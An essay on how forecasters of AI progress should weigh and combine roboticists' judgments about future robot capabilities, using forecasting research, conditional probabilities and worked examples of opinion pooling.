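The headline of the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) reflects the optimism of speakers at its January meeting in Davos. Digital Watch's *Living Autonomously* (2026) lists three experts on a robotics panel there, two of them from robot companies. Shao Tianlan of MechMind Robotics said his company had delivered more than 10,000 intelligent robots in a year, more than in its previous eight years combined. Such growth shows demand, but it doesn't show that the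 hardest technical problems are solved. The World Economic Forum itself calls unstructured environments, which include homes, the next frontier.

Academics can have professional reasons for caution. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the interviewer asked whether 3,000 robotics researchers might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on people taking the field seriously without overhyping it. The interviewee disagreed because these researchers work with robots and know their limitations. That experience is a good reason to trust their views on today's robots, but a weaker reason to trust their predictions about how long the limitations will last.

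A forecaster who consults only founders of model companies, or only hardware researchers, will probably get a one-sided answer. These experts' interests don't make their claims false. Hausman may have chosen to build models because he already believed intelligence was the bottleneck.

### Does expertise make forecasts more accurate?

Philip Tetlock's research is the usual reason for doubting experts. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), it began in the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which raised the question of what made them experts. He then collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. Specialists were no more accurate on their own subjects than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules did better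 than both. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

Forecasters can't tell from credentials alone who is right in a disagreement about robotics. For example, according to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect that training humanoids the way chatbots are trained will give them very broad abilities within a few years, while Ken Goldberg and other roboticists disagree.

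Still, Tetlock's result applies to only some questions about robots. A roboticist can repeat a grasp a hundred times in an afternoon and see why it fails, which a political analyst can't do with a revolution. This fast feedback should make roboticists good judges of what robots can do now and of the next technical obstacle. Predicting when millions of households will own a robot is more like Tetlock's questions, because feedback takes years and much depends on prices, laws and taste.

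A more recent comparison included technology questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting all sorts of events), about threats to humanity and related developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the first 38 questions to resolve, specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

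That equality hides large differences between subjects. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. On two green technologies, the superforecasters were closer:

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual figure | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median |
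| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 10,000 | 320,000 | 600,000 |

Specialists and generalists both expected too little progress in AI software and too much in new physical equipment, and specialists expected more than generalists in both cases. Robots combine software and physical equipment, so specialists' higher expectations might prove more accurate if robots advance like software, and generalists' lower ones if they advance like hydrogen plants. The study covered bioweapons, energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI, so it offers no direct evidence about robots.

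Training may still matter. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, or at about the third percentile. The generalists who matched the specialists had already shown unusual skill, and AI forecasters without a comparable record can't assume they would do as well on robots.

In the same study, individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that continued the current trend, so a forecaster should begin with a trend where one exists. There are reasonable trends for robot shipments, but hardly any for reliability at household tasks. The median of many forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. So when a forecaster doesn't know which roboticist to believe, combining several roboticists' forecasts is better supported than choosing one.

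But the institute found no reliable link between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views about risks by 2100. A roboticist who correctly predicts how well robots will do laundry next year may still be wrong about what they will be able to do in 2040.

Generalists may also no longer consistently underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months the most, while AI specialists did better. But in the institute's spring survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than specialists expected. Superforecasters have apparently updated their views of AI in software, but this doesn't show that they understand robots.

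General forecasting skill is also becoming easier to obtain. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 AI systems finished about 12 points behind the professionals. A larger group doesn't help if most of the added members are poor forecasters. AI systems can read every published robotics paper but not the failure records that companies keep private, so interviews with people who run robots are becoming more valuable.

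### Judging outside one's field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts in one field judge questions in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. He points out that many questions belong to several fields and recommends that people hold opinions on such questions more modestly.

The question of whether robot factories will double their output every year spans both AI and robotics. An AI researcher who declares robot hands good enough is making a claim outside their field, as is a roboticist who declares that AI can't speed up research. If everyone stayed within their own field, nobody could answer the question. Forecasters therefore can't avoid making claims outside their expertise, but they can find out what knowledge they lack.

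Forecasters can fill gaps in their evidence by asking an operator how often people intervene, or by reading the conditions of a test. A lack of robotics skill is harder to fix because it affects what they notice. The person interviewed by Nautilus observed that humanoids can run and do backflips but can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Someone without robotics training might take the backflip as proof that robots can already make simpler movements. Watching a video with a roboticist might correct that mistake, though reading more announcements wouldn't.

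Ballantyne doesn't say how much modesty is enough. Forecasters who are modest about a claim should change the probability they give it, and to do that they need to know which part of the claim depends on someone else's field.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Take the claim that general AI will lead to an economy that doubles every few years because robots do most physical work. It combines at least five judgments:

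| Part of the claim | Knowledge required | Question to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do all office and research work by 2035 | AI forecasting | What can't current systems do, and how fast is that changing? |
| Robots can then do most manual jobs by 2040 | Robotics | Which jobs would still fail if the robot's software were excellent? |
| Factories can build enough of these robots | Manufacturing | Which part would run out first? |
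| Firms may use them and want to | Law and economics | What would a robot cost per hour, including repairs? |
| Output then doubles every few years | Economics, energy and robotics | How much human work remains? |

An AI forecaster has special expertise only in the first row. The second row requires knowledge of robotics, and so does part of the last, which depends on whether robots can repair power plants and other robots. A forecaster could mark those rows in the published forecast and name who supplied each estimate.

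Splitting a claim also shows which parts would still hold if robots turn out less capable than expected. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers, which requires better AI but not better robots. A forecaster can therefore defend a claim about AI-directed workers without consulting a roboticist, though it would help to consult someone who has managed a factory.

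Forecasters who split a claim into steps should estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Ten steps at 90% each give a total of only 35%, which is too low if success at one step makes the next more likely and the forecaster hasn't taken this into account. Asking "If general AI exists, how likely are capable robots?" avoids much of the problem. A few well-defined steps are better than a long list that makes almost anything look improbable.

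### Asking for conditional forecasts

A roboticist's overall forecast mixes opinions about robots with opinions about AI. Suppose two roboticists answer the same questions:

| Invented forecast | Roboticist A | Roboticist B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General AI by 2035 | 10% | 60% |
| Capable robots by 2040 if general AI arrives by 2035 | 80% | 15% |
| Capable robots by 2040 if it doesn't | 5% | 8% |
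| Capable robots by 2040 overall | 12.5% | 12.2% |

A's overall figure is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%, and B's is calculated the same way. A and B disagree despite their similar figures, since A doubts that the AI will arrive and B doubts that it would be enough. An AI forecaster who adopted A's 12.5% would be deferring to a roboticist about AI. The forecaster should ask for the conditional probabilities and use those instead.

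A forecast that is conditional on artificial general intelligence needs a precise definition of the term. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. Anyone who quoted 2050 as the date when AI could do every job would be making a claim about robots, which the experts hadn't been asked about.

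Forecasters also need to define the outcome. "Capable robots" might mean robots that can do 90% of today's manual jobs, with no more than three minutes of human help per hour and at a lower cost than a worker. Without a definition like this, one roboticist may picture a good laboratory demonstration and another a robot that has worked for a year in an ordinary warehouse.

Roboticists may also give low answers because they picture slightly better versions of today's AI. The forecaster can describe the condition more vividly, such as a million tireless engineers who can design and test anything in software but can't touch a machine. If an answer then rises from 20% to 50%, most of the disagreement was about what "general AI" meant. If it stays at 20%, the forecaster should ask what those engineers still couldn't solve.

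Forecasters without robotics training need to consult more than one roboticist, because one person's uncertainty doesn't include the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. If robot forecasts vary in the same way, the full spread is about 1.4 times as wide as one typical expert's. A useful panel would include people who train robot models, build robotic hands, operate robots for customers and repair them. Each should disclose any financial interest and give an answer before hearing the others.

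### Combining the answers

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance of general AI by 2035 and, if it arrives by then, a 70% chance of capable robots by 2040. The forecaster's probability that both will happen is 42% (0.6 × 0.7). A panel of roboticists puts the second probability at 20% instead of 70%. The forecaster trusts the panel more on robots, so they give its estimate a weight of 0.7 and their own a weight of 0.3.

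The simplest method is a linear pool, which is a weighted average:

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%

The other common method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For 70% they are 0.85, and for 20% they are −1.39. The weighted average is

0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × (−1.39) = −0.72

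which converts back to a probability of about 33%. Multiplying by the 60% for general AI gives a joint probability of about 20%, less than half the original 42%. The linear pool gives 21%.

The two methods give similar results here, but they can differ widely when one side is nearly certain. If the panel had said 1% instead of 20%, the linear pool would give 22% and the log-odds pool 5%. The log-odds method gives more weight to a confident answer, which is sensible if the panel has found a physical obstacle but misleading if the panel is overconfident. An answer of exactly 0% from the panel would force the log-odds result to zero, whatever the forecaster thought. When the results differ this much, the forecaster should find out why the panel is so sure before choosing a method.

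In this example the weight matters far more than the method:

| Weight on the forecaster | Robots, linear pool | Robots, log-odds pool | Joint claim, log-odds pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 54% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 43% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 12% |

No record of robot forecasts is good enough to show that 0.3 is the right weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison suggests a weight nearer 0.5 for a generalist with an excellent record. A forecaster who has never scored well on questions about hardware has less reason to use a weight that high. It is best to choose a weight before seeing the panel's answer, explain the choice, and publish the results for other weights.

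A second calculation shows which input most needs better evidence. With the weight at 0.3, changing the probability of general AI from 60% to 50% or 70% changes the probability of the joint claim to 16% or 23%. Keeping general AI at 60% and changing the panel's answer to 10% or 40% gives 13% or 30%. In this case, a few more interviews with roboticists could improve the joint estimate more than another month spent refining the AI forecast.

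The 20% is the chance of getting both general AI and capable robots. Robots might also become capable without general AI. If they had a 10% chance of doing so in the 40% of cases where general AI doesn't arrive, that would add 4 percentage points (0.4 × 0.1), for a total of about 24%. A headline that called 20% "the chance of capable robots" would therefore be wrong, even if the calculations behind it were correct.

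### Wording the claim

An invented forecaster might begin with this sentence: "There is a 42% chance that robots will be able to do most manual jobs by 2040." It gives no sign that the robots depend on general AI, or that the author has no training in robotics. A better version would be:

> The author estimates a 60% chance of general AI by 2035. If general AI arrives, the chance that robots will be able to do 90% of manual jobs by 2040 is 33%, which combines the author's estimate of 70% with a median of 20% from nine roboticists. The chance of both is 20%. It would be 12% using only the roboticists' median for robots, and 42% using only the author's estimate for robots.

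The longer version lets readers replace any number they distrust. Someone who puts the chance of general AI at 30% can halve the result. A roboticist can object to the 33% without arguing about AI timelines.

Denain and Rivière offer a good model of disclosure in their work on robot production. They state what they leave out, link most paragraphs to notes on their data and methods, and publish a spreadsheet of parts. This openness also makes errors easier to find, such as the mismatch between their doubling times and their figures for 2031.

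Their acknowledgements thank Amelia Michael, Benjamin Alt and Daniel Kokotajlo for feedback. Naming reviewers is useful, but it doesn't show whether they agreed. A forecaster could ask each reviewer for permission to include their view, such as "thinks the estimate for robot hands is too high". Reviewers who don't want to be quoted could at least answer a short anonymous poll.

### What if the roboticists are wrong?

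Forecasters who defer to roboticists can adopt their mistakes. After Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of Benjie Holson's household challenges, he told Scientific American that he had cut his estimate of how long home robots would take from at least 15 years to at least six. A forecaster who had adopted his earlier estimate would have been as surprised as he was. Asking more roboticists wouldn't have helped if they had all made the same assumption, because averaging their estimates removes only errors that differ between people.

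This is a good reason to ask for arguments as well as probabilities. Holson believed that turning a key requires a sense of force. Anyone who had recorded that belief next to his forecast would have known at once which part to revise, and could not have learned this from "15 years" alone.

Forecasters also have reason to keep some weight on their own view, provided they can say what the roboticists have missed. For example, an AI forecaster is competent to object that an estimate assumes people will design the simulations, when AI will automate that work. The claim that experts are always too pessimistic is too general to serve as an objection, especially since the executives who promised self-driving cars were far too optimistic. The panel's members can revise their own forecasts if they accept the specific objection, or explain to the forecaster why they reject it.

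Deference to roboticists therefore works best when it is partial and temporary. Forecasters should rely on them most for what robots can do now and why they fail, and less for how fast AI research will progress. Forecasters should consult them again after any result that contradicts a reason they gave, rather than wait for a yearly update.

### What if the headline number stays the same?

Another objection, that disclaimers are worthless if the forecasted number doesn't change, is largely right. The commenter who wrote "I'm not an expert" still told readers that software was the bottleneck, and a reader in a hurry would remember that claim. An admission of ignorance at the bottom of a page can even make the forecast above it seem more trustworthy, because the author sounds careful.

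Qualifications also get lost when other people summarise a forecast. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that a summary of a Forecasting Research Institute survey left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment had its own reasons to object, because it sells forecasts by superforecasters and the survey was about when AI would beat them. But the institute has also dropped a qualification itself. Its post *Introducing LEAP* first reported one result as a plain probability, although the question had asked people to predict what the panel would later conclude. Readers noticed, and the institute corrected both the post and the report.

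Forecasters without robotics training should adjust their estimates to account for the missing expertise, and state the condition in the same sentence as the number. In the worked example, consulting roboticists lowers the probability of the joint claim from 42% to about 20%, so the headline should use the lower figure. A forecaster who admits to knowing little about robots but still publishes 42% may have a good reason, such as a panel independently giving the same 70% estimate, but should state it.

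A forecaster who has no panel to ask and no time to assemble one could publish the 60% for general AI, leave the conditional probability for robots open, and show how the conclusion depends on it. The joint probability would be 6% if the conditional probability is 10%, 30% if it is 50%, and 54% if it is 90%. This would be better than moving the 70% toward 50% to seem modest, because 50% is also a claim about robots.
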